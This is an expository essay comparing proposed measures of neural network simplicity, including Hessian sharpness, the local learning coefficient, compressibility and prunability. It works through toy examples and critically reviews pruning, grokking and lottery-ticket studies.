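Other definitions of sharpness also fail. One is the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance of the solution. Shrinking the first layer can make this rise large, because it brings the solution within that distance of a network whose first layer is zero, which outputs a constant and has a high loss. Another definition uses the volume of the connected low-loss region, but this makes all non-trivial minima look equally flat, because the volume is infinite for all of them. In the one-neuron example, the region is a band around the curve w1·w2 = 1. The band gets thinner as w1 grows, but too slowly for its area to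 be finite.

Dinh and colleagues accept the experimental finding that minima which generalize well tend to be flatter. They object to using flatness to explain this without saying why one set of coordinates is the right one. A change of coordinates can make any given minimum flatter or sharper, so the objection seems decisive against raw curvature as a definition of simplicity.

Rescaling the weights doesn't change the rank of the Hessian. It turns the Hessian H into D·H·D, where D is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, and multiplying by such a matrix preserves rank. So of the forum argument's two quantities, rescaling can change the size of the independent features but not their number.

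### The local learning coefficient

The rank still leaves out all terms beyond second order, as the example with the single solution (0, 0) showed. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure that includes these higher-order terms. The measure builds on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

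Let w* be a solution and V(ε) the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), c is a positive constant, and the multiplicity m is a positive integer, often 1, in which case the logarithm disappears. The loss here is averaged over the whole data distribution, not just the training set. If λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so a relatively large share of the nearby settings remains good even under a strict tolerance.

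A few losses with two weights, each with a minimum at (0, 0), show what λ measures:

| Loss | Hessian rank | Volume is proportional to | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | 2 | ε | 1 |
| w1² | 1 | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| (w1² + w2²)² | 0 | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w1²·w2² | 0 | ε^(1/2)·log(1/ε), roughly | 1/2 |
| w1²·w2⁴ | 0 | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

In the first row, the loss fixes both weights, and each adds 1/2 to λ. In general, a model with d weights has λ = d/2 if the loss curves in every direction. In the second row, w2 is free and adds nothing. The last three rows have different volumes, but the Hessian is zero in all of them and so doesn't distinguish them. The fourth row has a logarithm because m = 2. A reply to *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* makes the same point about the Hessian with the loss w^(2k), for which λ = 1/(2k). The second derivative at w = 0 is zero for every k above 1, but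 the basin gets broader as k grows.

The LLC, λ, can also be interpreted in bits. For a small loss tolerance ε, specifying the low-loss region takes about λ·log2(1/ε) bits, so halving ε adds about λ bits.

In the two-input example, the loss is E[x²]·(w1 + w2 − 1)². The settings with a loss below ε form a strip along the line of solutions, with a width proportional to √ε. The strip is equally wide at A and B, so the volume around each is proportional to ε^(1/2), and λ = 1/2 at both. The LLC is the same for the solution that uses one input and the solution that averages both, because the data only constrain the sum of the weights.

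The LLC describes behavior in the limit of very small tolerances, which can differ from behavior at a practical tolerance. Suppose the two inputs differ slightly, so that B has a loss of 0.0001. A is then the only perfect solution, and its LLC is 1, however small the difference between the inputs. But at a tolerance of 0.01, the acceptable settings still form a long strip that includes both A and B.

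Rescaling doesn't affect the LLC. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables near the solution. Such a change stretches or shrinks small volumes by a limited factor, which alters the constant c but not the exponent. Curvature is part of c, so the LLC excludes the quantity that Dinh and colleagues manipulated.

Watanabe's theory also says why a learner might prefer a low λ. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every weight setting and raises the probability of those that predict the data well. After n examples, the total probability near a solution depends on

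n·L + λ·log n

where L is the loss at the solution, and a lower value means a higher probability. Suppose one solution has λ = 10 and another has λ = 50 but a loss that is lower by 0.01. With 1,000 examples, the second solution saves 10 on loss and pays 276 for complexity, so the learner prefers the first. With 100,000 examples, it saves 1,000 and pays 460, so the preference reverses. Stochastic gradient descent isn't Bayesian, and how far this carries over to ordinary training is an empirical question.

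### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can calculate the LLC of a typical trained network, so Lau and colleagues estimate it. Starting at the trained weights w*, they take gradient steps with added random noise and record the loss along the way. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ·(average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

where β controls how strongly the loss guides the samples. A penalty of (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² keeps them close to w*. If random movement barely raises the loss, the estimate is low.

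The estimates were accurate for deep linear networks (networks without the non-linear function) with up to 100 million weights, where theory gives the true values. When Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates and better test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most cases. Nobody knows the true LLC of ResNet18, so only the comparison between runs is informative.

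The estimate need not share the LLC's invariance, because the penalty measures ordinary distance in the weights as they are written. When the loss is quadratic, a direction with curvature h contributes

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate, although its true contribution is ½. Take the one-neuron network with E[x²] = 1, nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the values that a later study used for language models. The estimate is about 0.14 at (1, 1) and 0.48 at (10, 0.1), for the same function. With γ = 1, both estimates are within 1% of the correct value.

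A weak penalty is also risky because the samples must cover the minimum under study without straying into its neighbours, as *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains. An experiment by Lau and colleagues confirms the invariance to rescaling, so well-chosen settings can preserve it, but the estimator doesn't guarantee it. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids the penalty by estimating the local volume directly. Its method measures the change in the network's predictions instead of the rise in loss, so it also works far from a minimum.

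### From volume to code length

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect the learning coefficient to two-part codes. They study redundancy, the extra length of a message compared with one written by a sender who already knew the true distribution of the data. They prove that there is a two-part code whose redundancy for n examples is

R_n = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

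where O(1) stands for a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

The sender and receiver first agree on a finite list of distributions, chosen so that every distribution the network can express is within ε of one on the list. Items that correspond to a large volume of weights get short codewords, of length log(total volume / V(ε)). A finer list makes the first part of the message longer and the second part shorter. The best compromise is an ε of about 1/n, because a finer list would add more bits to the first part than it would save in the second over n examples. Putting ε = 1/n into λ·log(1/ε) gives λ log n. The leading term for the two-input example would be about 10 bits for a million examples, or 20 bits if the data constrained both weights separately.

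The theorem has several assumptions:

- The examples are independent draws from one distribution, which the network can represent exactly.
- There are finitely many possible outcomes, and every weight setting gives each of them at least some fixed positive probability.
- The weights lie in a bounded region, and the loss is an analytic function of them, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. The kink in ReLU generally violates this.

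Urdshals and colleagues say the restriction to finitely many outcomes is only for convenience, but they call the assumption of independence a severe weakness when the data is language. They suggest treating each stretch of text that fills the model's input as one example. The λ in the theorem is defined over the whole set of best weight settings, so it may differ from the LLC of the solution that training finds.

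For a particular solution, they give a less formal argument about quantization, which means rounding every weight to a grid. If a network has d weights and the grid spacing is h, each cell of the grid has a volume of about h^d. Setting this equal to V(ε) gives the number of bits needed per weight:

b ≈ (λ/d)·log2(1/ε)

The argument compares volumes, but a cell with a small enough volume can extend outside the low-loss region. In the two-input example, with E[x²] = 1 and a tolerance of 0.0001, the formula gives 3.3 bits per weight, or a grid spacing of 0.1. Rounding can then shift each weight by 0.05 and their sum by 0.1, which raises the loss to 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. Guaranteeing the tolerance requires a spacing of 0.01, or 6.6 bits per weight. The formula gives the correct total information needed, but rounding each weight separately can't use the freedom to change both together.

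### The test on Pythia

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. For each checkpoint, they estimated the LLC and looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. A rise of 0.5 lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 39%. They chose this tolerance because the loss curves bend sharply near it. Other tolerances gave similar results.

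Checkpoints with higher LLC estimates needed finer grids. Within each model, the number of grid levels rose linearly with the LLC estimate, with R² values of at least 0.98, though the fits cover only selected ranges of checkpoints and leave out the points that depart from the line.

This result calls for some caution. The formula predicts a linear relationship between the LLC and the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the fits use the number of levels itself. A line and an exponential curve look alike only over a narrow range. The LLC also rises with the training step, and plotting the grid levels against the step gives similar curves, so anything else that increases steadily during training might fit about as well. A stronger test would compare models with the same amount of training but different LLCs.

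Another problem is that the estimates are only in the hundreds, for models with millions or billions of weights. If a model with 6.9 billion weights had an LLC of 500, the formula would give less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight at this tolerance. Urdshals and colleagues call such estimates unrealistic. They add that the results depend on β, and that the only theoretically justified value makes the estimates unstable. They therefore compare checkpoints of one model under the same settings, hypothesizing that the errors don't distort the trend.

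If the trend is right, these language models become more complex as they learn, whereas DeMoss and colleagues saw complexity fall late in grokking. This is compatible with the Bayesian trade-off, in which a lower loss can outweigh a higher λ.

Other ways of damaging the models gave less regular results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with low-rank approximations, checkpoints with higher LLCs mostly tolerated less compression, but the relationship levelled off late in the training of the largest model. Adding noise proportional to each weight gave the expected trend, but adding noise of a fixed size gave a more complicated one.

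They also tried pruning the models by removing attention heads at random, retraining for 1,000 steps at a tenth of the original learning rate, and recording the lowest loss. They didn't compare the resulting curves with the LLC because several were too jagged. Removing heads at random would be a weak test anyway, because the loss depends on which heads are removed and how much of the damage retraining repairs. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether networks with low LLCs are easier to prune.

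### Simplicity that rewards error correction

In principle, a low LLC and a short description also need not occur together. Researchers in singular learning theory have shown this with programs instead of neural networks. They consider a Bayesian learner that tries to infer a program from examples of its output. Each time the machine running the program reads a certain symbol of the code, it misreads that symbol with probability e. Because e can vary continuously, it plays the role of a weight, and the correct program has e = 0.

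If a single misreading spoils the output, the output is wrong with probability about e. The loss in this setting is proportional to the square of that probability, e², so the symbol adds 1/2 to λ, like an ordinary weight. If the program instead runs the relevant step three times and takes a majority vote, the output is wrong only when at least two of the three readings fail, which has probability about 3e². The loss is then proportional to e⁴, and the symbol adds only 1/4. More generally, if the program still gives the right output after up to s misreadings of a symbol, that symbol adds at most 1/(s + 2).

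The learner therefore prefers the more error-tolerant of two equally long and equally accurate programs. It may even prefer a longer program. For example, if the symbols' contributions to λ are additive, 12 symbols protected by a majority vote give λ = 3, which is lower than the λ = 4 given by 8 unprotected symbols.

Researchers don't know whether neural network training has the same preference. One possible example is the backup heads found in language models, which are attention heads that take over when another head stops working. Backup heads add non-zero weights, so they make a network more complex by weight count, even if the protection they provide lowers its LLC.

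## Simplicity as the share of weights that can be removed

Neither the Hessian nor the LLC distinguishes A = (1, 0) from B = (0.5, 0.5) in the two-input example, although A makes no use of its second weight. Pruning does distinguish them, because it tests what happens when a weight is gone. Kuhn and colleagues turned this test into a measure of simplicity that they call prunability. It is the smallest fraction of a trained network's weights that one can keep without raising the training loss by more than a fixed percentage. In symbols, it is the smallest α for which

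L(φ(w, α)) ≤ (1 + β)·L(w)

Here w stands for the trained weights, L is the training loss, and φ(w, α) gives the weights after pruning sets a fraction 1 − α of them to zero. The relative tolerance β is 0.1, so if a network has a training loss of 0.20, pruning may raise it to at most 0.22. The pruned network is not retrained. Despite the name, a low prunability means that the network is easy to prune, and therefore simple.

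To find α, Kuhn and colleagues first remove the smallest 98% of the weights, then try smaller and smaller cuts until the loss is within the limit. The lowest α they can find is therefore 2%.

In the two-input example, removing A's second weight does not raise its loss because that weight is already zero, so A's prunability is 1/2. Removing either of B's weights halves its output and raises its loss from 0 to E[x²]/4, a quarter of the mean squared input. B needs both weights, so A is simpler.

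But a relative tolerance doesn't really work here. Both solutions have zero loss, so the percentage rise is undefined, and the formula as written allows no rise at all. The solution (0.999, 0.001) would then score as badly as B, even though removing its second weight raises the loss by only a millionth of E[x²]. An absolute tolerance avoids this, but somebody has to choose it, and A and B tie at any value from E[x²]/4 up to E[x²].

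Classifiers rarely have this problem in full, because their cross-entropy loss never reaches zero. But a loss of 0.001 is allowed to rise by only 0.0001, while a loss of 0.1 is allowed to rise by 0.01, so networks that fit better face a stricter test. This may not matter much in practice, since Kuhn and colleagues report that the choice of β made little difference to their results and that prunability shared almost no information with the final training loss.

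### The bound behind the measure

The motivation for prunability comes from a PAC-Bayesian bound ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). Bounds of this type apply to a network drawn at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the training data. They compare Q with a distribution P that someone fixed before seeing the data. In the version that Kuhn and colleagues take from McAllester, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every Q:

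expected error on new data ≤ expected training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + log(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1))]

where m is the number of training examples. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. It equals the extra length of a message that describes draws from Q in a code designed for P, so this is again a description length.

McAllester applied the bound to dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. To draw a network from Q, one adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every trained weight, then sets each weight to zero with probability α. P works the same way but starts from zero instead of the trained weights. Since both distributions delete weights equally often, a deleted weight adds nothing to the divergence. A surviving weight w adds w²/2, and each weight survives with probability 1 − α, so

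KL(Q‖P) = (1 − α)/2 · ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The more weights a network can lose without harm, the smaller this term and the stronger the guarantee. Kuhn and colleagues pick the largest α that keeps the expected training error within the tolerance. They also add log c to the numerator under the root, because trying c different values of α gives chance more opportunities.

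In this bound, α is the share of weights removed, but in the definition of prunability α is the share kept. A network that can lose 90% of its weights has α = 0.9 in the bound and α = 0.1 in the definition.

The bound supports the measure only loosely. It applies to networks with random deletions and added noise, whereas magnitude pruning produces one particular network without noise. The noise has a scale of 1, far larger than most trained weights, so it would ruin most networks. Scaling up the weights would reduce the noise's effect, but it would also increase ‖w‖². Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is vacuous for many large networks and regard their experiments as the main contribution.

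### The 2021 experiment

Kuhn and colleagues trained 324 convolutional networks on the CIFAR-10 image collection. The networks differed in width, depth, dropout rate, weight decay, random starting weights and data augmentation (randomly cropping, flipping and shifting the training images). For each network, they calculated the generalization gap, the error on new images minus the error on training images.

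They compared measures by Kendall's rank correlation. It is the share of network pairs that two rankings order the same way, minus the share they order differently. A correlation of 0.65 means the rankings agree on about 82% of pairs.

| Measure | Correlation with the gap | Average correlation when one setting varies |
|---|---|---|
| Margins | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Summed training loss | 0.71 | 0.25 |
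| Prunability, smallest weights first | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Prunability, random weights | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Robustness to random weight noise | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Number of weights left after pruning | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Margins measure how far the training examples are from the boundaries between classes. They did best, but using them requires fitting a regression to many trained networks. Summed training loss is the total loss over the training run, so it measures how fast a network learns. Robustness to weight noise is a version of flatness.

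Prunability did much better than flatness on the overall ranking, but the two are almost equal in the last column, which averages the correlations found when only one training setting varies at a time. For prunability, the correlation was 0.70 when only the dropout rate varied, 0.23 for depth, 0.16 for width, 0.01 for data augmentation and −0.001 for weight decay. Most of prunability's overall success therefore seems to come from dropout. Dropout trains a network to work with parts missing, so it could make networks easier to prune and also help them generalize, without either effect causing the other.

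Weight decay may affect prunability in two opposite ways. It shrinks unused weights towards zero, which makes them safe to remove, but in the two-input example it also favours B, which uses both weights. That might explain the lack of correlation, though nobody has tested it.

Kuhn and colleagues also looked for signs of a causal link between prunability and generalization. They calculated how much knowing which of two networks has the lower prunability helps in guessing which has the smaller generalization gap, given up to two of the training settings. On a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (certainty), prunability scored 0.032 and margins 0.176. They conclude that a direct causal connection is somewhat less likely.

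Another test used double descent, in which test loss falls, rises and falls again as networks get larger. Measures that only grow with size can't match this pattern. Across convolutional networks of 32 widths trained on CIFAR-100, prunability had a correlation of 0.36 with test loss, the highest of the measures tested, but only 0.13 with test error. For ResNet18, its correlations were 0.48 with test loss and 0.76 with test error, and those of noise robustness were nearly as high, at 0.45 and 0.74. The 0.76 may partly reflect size alone, because a weight norm that tends to grow with the network had a correlation of −0.92 with test error.

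Pruning is a way of moving the weights, so Kuhn and colleagues tested whether prunability measures anything beyond flatness. They compared pruning with moving the same weights by the same total distance in a random direction. Pruning generally raised the training loss more than the random move did, but in ResNet18 it sometimes lowered the test loss, which the random move never did. They suspect this explains why prunability is the better predictor. In their other architecture, however, pruning did not lower the test loss.

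### Adding weights that do nothing

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and needs only 100 of them, so its prunability is 10%. If we add 9,000 weights that have no effect on the output, the same 100 weights still compute the function, but prunability falls to 1%, which makes the network ten times simpler by this measure.

Counting the surviving weights avoids the problem, because the count is 100 both times. But the count had a correlation of only 0.04 with the generalization gap. The count and the share always rank networks with the same total number of weights identically, so they can differ only when width or depth varies. When width varied, the correlation was 0.16 for the share and −0.09 for the count. When depth varied, it was 0.23 for the share and −0.38 for the count. The share does better in these cases only because it divides by the size of the network, and larger networks happened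 to have smaller gaps. When only depth varied, ranking the networks by size alone, from largest to smallest, would have given a correlation of 0.42, well above the share's 0.23.

The padding example does not seem to count against prunability as a predictor of the generalization gap, because nobody trains networks padded in this way. Kuhn and colleagues compare networks as training left them, and in a wide network all the weights were available for fitting the data. If training made little use of them, this may reveal something about the solution it found. Prunability still fails as a definition of simplicity, however, because the padded and unpadded networks contain the same working parts.

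Real networks also have idle weights. In images of handwritten digits, for example, the pixels at the edges are almost always blank, so the weights attached to them do almost nothing. In *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise*, Arora, Irto and colleagues (2023) pruned networks of different sizes trained on such images. Their smallest three-layer network had 45,200 weights and did best on new images when 6,061 of them, or 13%, were kept. The largest had 8,841,000 and did best with 17,094, or 0.2%. The share kept fell by a factor of about 70 even though the number of weights kept nearly tripled, and the two full networks had similar test errors of 10.5% and 9.1%. The procedure includes retraining, so these shares don't measure prunability in the original sense, but network size affects them in the same way.

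Rescaling is also a problem for this definition, as it was for curvature. If we divide a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 100 and multiply its outgoing weights by 100, the incoming weights will be among the first that magnitude pruning removes.

Random pruning avoids both problems. It ignores the size of the weights, and each of the 100 needed weights has the same chance of being removed however many idle ones there are. But it measures whether a network can lose any of its parts and still work. If all 100 weights are essential, randomly removing just 1% of the network has a 63% chance of breaking it. A network that scores well, like the majority vote that lowers the LLC, may well need more weights.

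### Does pruned size follow the difficulty of the task?

If the number of weights left after pruning measures simplicity, harder tasks should leave more of them. Arora and colleagues tested this with networks trained on partly wrong labels. They pruned in rounds and retrained each time. The test error rose and then fell, often below the full network's. They call the number of weights left where the test error was lowest the effective number of parameters.

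They generated two tasks with 100-dimensional inputs. In the easier one, a single plane separates the two classes. In the harder one, each class consists of two clusters, and separating them takes two planes. The best pruned networks had about 200 to 500 weights on the easier task and 250 to 1,000 on the harder one. The number of planes may not explain all of this difference, because 5% of the labels were wrong in the easier task and 25% in the harder one.

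On CIFAR-10, the best network had 16,312 weights for five image classes and 39,843 for all ten. Each round of pruning removes 20% of the remaining weights, so the possible sizes are far apart. Seven, eight and nine classes all gave about 31,870 weights, one step below the result for ten. The size of the starting network mattered more than the number of classes. When the starting network grew about 200-fold, the pruned network grew about 3.5-fold.

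Pruned size therefore followed task difficulty in this study when the starting network stayed the same. The study is less informative about memorisation, because Arora and colleagues did not test the effect of varying the share of wrong labels. Their best pruned networks no longer fitted all the training labels, so pruning had probably removed some of what the networks had memorised. A limit on the training loss would have stopped the pruning earlier, because forgetting the wrong labels raises that loss.

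In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) pruned networks without retraining them. The networks were all the same size, so the share of weights removed and the number removed are equivalent measures. Each network had 64 hidden neurons and learned to tell two digits apart, either an easy pair (0 and 7) or a pair that look alike (7 and 9). As the smallest weights were removed, accuracy on new images dropped much sooner for the harder pair, so the harder task again needed more weights. The same happened with pictures of clothing.

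Jankowski and colleagues also replaced every weight with its sign, +1 or −1. The networks for the easy pair still worked fairly well, but those for the hard pair fell to near-chance accuracy. Harder tasks may therefore need more bits per weight as well as more weights, and prunability measures only the number of weights needed.

Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, ran a similar test on networks with 2 to 64 hidden neurons, using five pairs of digits. For 0 and 1, most networks showed no noticeable change in performance after losing 99% of their weights, while for 4 and 9 there was a small drop. Serious damage was rare and mostly affected networks that were barely large enough for their task. This also fits the idle-weights objection, since a network with few idle weights can't lose a large share of its weights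 without damage.

*Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning* (Pesce, He and Caldarelli, 2026) gives weaker support. The researchers removed connections in 5,000 steps, retraining after each, from networks that classified either handwritten digits or cursive Japanese characters, which are harder to classify. Performance held up until about 98% of the connections were gone and then collapsed. In the fully connected network, the collapse came with less than 1% of connections remaining for the digits and about 1.2% for the characters. Accuracy on the characters began to fall earlier and fell more gradually, so difficulty affected the start of the decline more than the point of collapse.

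An abrupt collapse makes the threshold easy to measure, because the exact tolerance hardly matters. But a threshold that barely changes between tasks may depend more on the network than on the task. Pesce and colleagues compare the collapse to percolation, the sudden loss of connected paths when one removes links from a grid at random. If the network fails because too few paths connect input to output, the threshold doesn't measure how simple the network's function is.

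### Memorising and generalising with the same network

In grokking, a network goes from memorising to generalising while the task and the number of weights stay the same, which offers a way to separate memorisation from task difficulty. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on inputs of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1. The correct output was the product of three of the numbers, and the networks had to learn which three. Long after fitting all 1,000 training examples, the networks jumped from chance to 100% accuracy on new ones.

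At many points during training, the researchers ranked the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that gave exactly the same predictions as the full network. This is structured pruning with no tolerance for changed predictions. The set shrank by orders of magnitude when the network began to generalize. Training accuracy had been perfect for a long time by then, so it can't explain the change. In this case, pruned size tracked memorization, since the network needed far more neurons when it was memorizing than when it was generalizing.

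Most of the neurons that survived contributed little while the network was memorising, but their weights then grew rapidly while most other neurons faded. Magnitude pruning during the memorising phase could therefore have removed the neurons that later solved the task.

In five runs, the final sets had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Merrill and colleagues point out that 8 neurons can compute the product by checking each of the 2³ = 8 combinations of three inputs, and they found a more economical design with 6. They suspect that the trained networks use something similar. But 4 neurons are enough. If X is the sum of the three inputs, then

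1 + 2·ReLU(X − 1) − ReLU(X + 1) − ReLU(−X − 1)

gives the right answer in every case (the constant 1 takes up one neuron). For X = 3, for example, it is 1 + 4 − 4 − 0 = 1. None of the five runs found this solution. Pruning revealed how many neurons the trained solution used, which was up to twice what the function needs.

How well a pruned network generalizes depends on which weights survive, not only on how many. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, pruned networks that had already grokked, reset the surviving weights to their starting values and trained again. These subnetworks generalized almost as soon as they fitted the training data. Equally sparse subnetworks chosen by three other pruning methods had no such advantage.

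### Language models

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2021 experiment on language models, which would require training hundreds of them with different settings. Studies that prune existing models do provide evidence about some of its findings, such as that larger networks can lose a larger share of their weights.

That trend depends on the pruning method. *SparseGPT* (2023) reports that under magnitude pruning, larger language models generally lost accuracy faster than smaller ones, the opposite of what Kuhn and colleagues found for image classifiers. Magnitude pruning could remove at most 10% of the weights in OPT-175B, which has 175 billion, before accuracy fell seriously. The SparseGPT method, which also adjusts the remaining weights, could remove up to 60% with a comparable loss of accuracy. The share of weights the model needs is therefore about 90% under magnitude pruning and 40% under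 SparseGPT. Magnitude pruning could remove up to 30% of the weights in BLOOM-176B, a model of almost the same size.

Newer work mostly finds that larger models are easier to prune. *COMPACT* (2025) states that most pruning methods become more effective as language models grow, and in *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) the smaller Qwen3 models were harder to prune heavily. But *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic* (2026) found that size clearly helped only in vision models. Among models that turn text into numerical representations, the model family mattered more than the size.

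The link with task difficulty has held up better. *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models* (2023) pruned models before training them further on specific tasks, and found that the point at which performance fell sharply depended on the task, not the size of the model. On one language-understanding task, BERT-base could lose about 60% of its weights before the drop, while OPT-1.3B, roughly ten times larger, could lose only 40%. *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023) also reports that removing small weights does more harm on harder tasks, even after further training. One way it made tasks harder was to provide fewer training examples, which is a different kind of difficulty from a more complex rule.

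Even tasks that a model always gets right can differ in how much pruning they withstand. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) selected 28 programming problems that a Qwen model had solved in every attempt, and split them by the length of the model's answers. With 30% of its feed-forward layers removed (the parts that process each position in the text separately), the model succeeded in 65.0% of attempts at the problems with short answers and 29.9% of attempts at those with long ones. The problems with long answers may be harder, but long answers also give a pruned model more chances to make a mistake. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) similarly found that pruned models often fail at generating text but still do well on tasks that don't require it.

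*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) used a benchmark to identify redundant attention heads in GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models, then removed them. The models then reproduced far fewer passages of their training text word for word, while their benchmark performance stayed about the same or improved. Removing heads at random also reduced memorisation but badly damaged the models' general ability. The redundant heads count as removable if the tolerance is based on benchmark scores, but some of them might not if it is based on training loss, as in the definition of prunability, because the memorised passages are part of the training data.

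## Winning tickets and the sparsest equivalent network

Unlike the test behind prunability, most pruning research retrains the surviving weights. Whether the size of the surviving subnetwork then says anything about the original solution depends on which of three sizes one means:

- The *as-is size* is the smallest number of weights one can keep, at their trained values, without raising the loss beyond the tolerance. Prunability is this number divided by the size of the network.
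- The *retrained size* is the smallest number of weights one can keep if one then trains the survivors again.
- The *equivalent size* is the number of non-zero weights in the sparsest network that computes the same function, whether or not pruning could ever reach it.

In the two-input model, f = w1·x1 + w2·x2, the three sizes at zero tolerance are:

| Solution | As-is size | Retrained size | Equivalent size |
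|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B = (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (2, −1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The retrained size is 1 for every solution, because x1 equals x2 in the training data and either weight alone can fit the data once it grows to 1. We therefore can't use the retrained size to identify which solution training found. The equivalent size of B is 2, since no single weight can average two different inputs. Pruning and retraining B gives a network with one weight, which is possible only because the new network computes a different function.

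B's two weights are the same size, so magnitude pruning may remove either one. If it removes w2, retraining raises w1 from 0.5 to 1 and ends at (1, 0). If it removes w1, retraining ends at (0, 1). The two networks are equally sparse and fit the training data perfectly, but on the input (3, 1) they output 3 and 1, while B outputs 2.

### Pruning with rewinding

The best-known experiments on retrained subnetworks come from Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. Their method is now called iterative magnitude pruning with rewinding:

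1. Give the network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove a fixed share of the remaining weights, often 20%, starting with those closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in the saved copy. This is the rewinding.
5. Go back to step 2, keeping the removed weights at zero, until few enough weights are left. Then train the survivors one last time.

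The weights left after pruning, reset to their starting values, form a winning ticket if there are far fewer of them than in the full network and they can be trained to match its test accuracy in no more training steps. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a dense network with random starting weights contains such a subnetwork. Two networks can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes, so a winning ticket may compute a different function from the full network.

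Frankle and Carbin first used LeNet, a small fully connected network with 266,000 weights, to classify MNIST's handwritten digits. The subnetworks learned faster as they shrank, until 21.1% of the weights remained. At that size, they reached their lowest loss on held-out images 38% sooner than the full network. Accuracy was highest with 13.5% of the weights, when it was more than 0.3 percentage points above the full network's. It fell back to the full network's level at 3.6%, or about 9,600 weights.

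They then kept the masks but gave the surviving weights new random starting values. Accuracy fell below the full network's once 21.1% of the weights were left, compared with 2.9% for the winning tickets. With the same architecture, data and masks, networks with new starting values therefore needed about seven times as many weights to match the full network's accuracy.

Starting values mattered less after moderate pruning. With up to 80% of its weights removed, the image classifier VGG-19 could start from new random values and still match the full network. The method was less reliable on deeper networks. At VGG-19's usual learning rate, it found winning tickets only when training started at a lower rate and increased it gradually. For the classifier ResNet-18, even a gradual increase to the usual rate produced no winning tickets.

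Later researchers often reset the surviving weights to values saved shortly after training began. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) review this work in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* and note that it weakens the idea that a ticket consists of lucky starting values, because the surviving weights now start with some of the full network's training.

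Finding a winning ticket would reveal something about the original solution if ordinary training had already relied on that subnetwork. Frankle and Carbin conjecture something close to this, that stochastic gradient descent "seeks out and trains" a well-initialized subnetwork, but they say they haven't tested it. They found that the weights in winning tickets move further during training than the other weights. This fits the conjecture but isn't strong evidence for it, because magnitude pruning tends to keep weights that have grown.

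In the two-input model, the random initial weights alone determine the ticket. Training keeps the difference between the two weights fixed, so the weight that starts higher ends with the larger magnitude, and pruning removes the other. The procedure goes from (0.3, −0.1) to (1, 0), and from (−0.1, 0.3) to (0, 1). One can infer from the ticket which weight started higher, but not which input matters.

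### One ridge, one skeleton?

In 2022, a forum post proposed that all good solutions share one sparse core, so that pruning any of them would reveal how the others work. *Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge* came out of a research sprint of a week and a half at SERI MATS, a training programme for AI alignment researchers. It defines a network's skeleton as the weights and neurons whose removal would ruin the loss. The argument has four steps:

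1. An overparameterised network has so many superfluous weights that its optimal settings all lie on one connected ridge. (The post acknowledges that this is disputed.)
2. Moving along the ridge in small steps, with the loss held constant, can't change how the network works. Getting from one mechanism to a very different one would mean passing through hybrids that don't work.
3. All models on the ridge therefore share a skeleton.
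4. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights (L1) moves a trained model along the ridge to a place where many weights are almost zero. Deleting those weights exposes the skeleton.

The two-input model satisfies the assumption of a connected ridge, since its solutions form a line. But moving along that line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) turns a network that uses only x1 into one that uses only x2. The loss stays at zero throughout, and the endpoints share no non-zero weights. The L1 penalty doesn't help either, because it is the same everywhere between the endpoints. Starting from B, the penalty shrinks both weights equally, and deleting tiny weights removes neither.

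The post describes a test of the idea on image classifiers. The researchers trained two networks on CIFAR-10, continued training with L1 penalties of several strengths, and deleted all weights below 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05. Accuracy barely changed. They then checked whether the pruned networks had become the same. Identical networks would agree even on meaningless inputs, so the researchers fed the networks handwritten digits, which were not in the training data, and measured how similar the outputs were.

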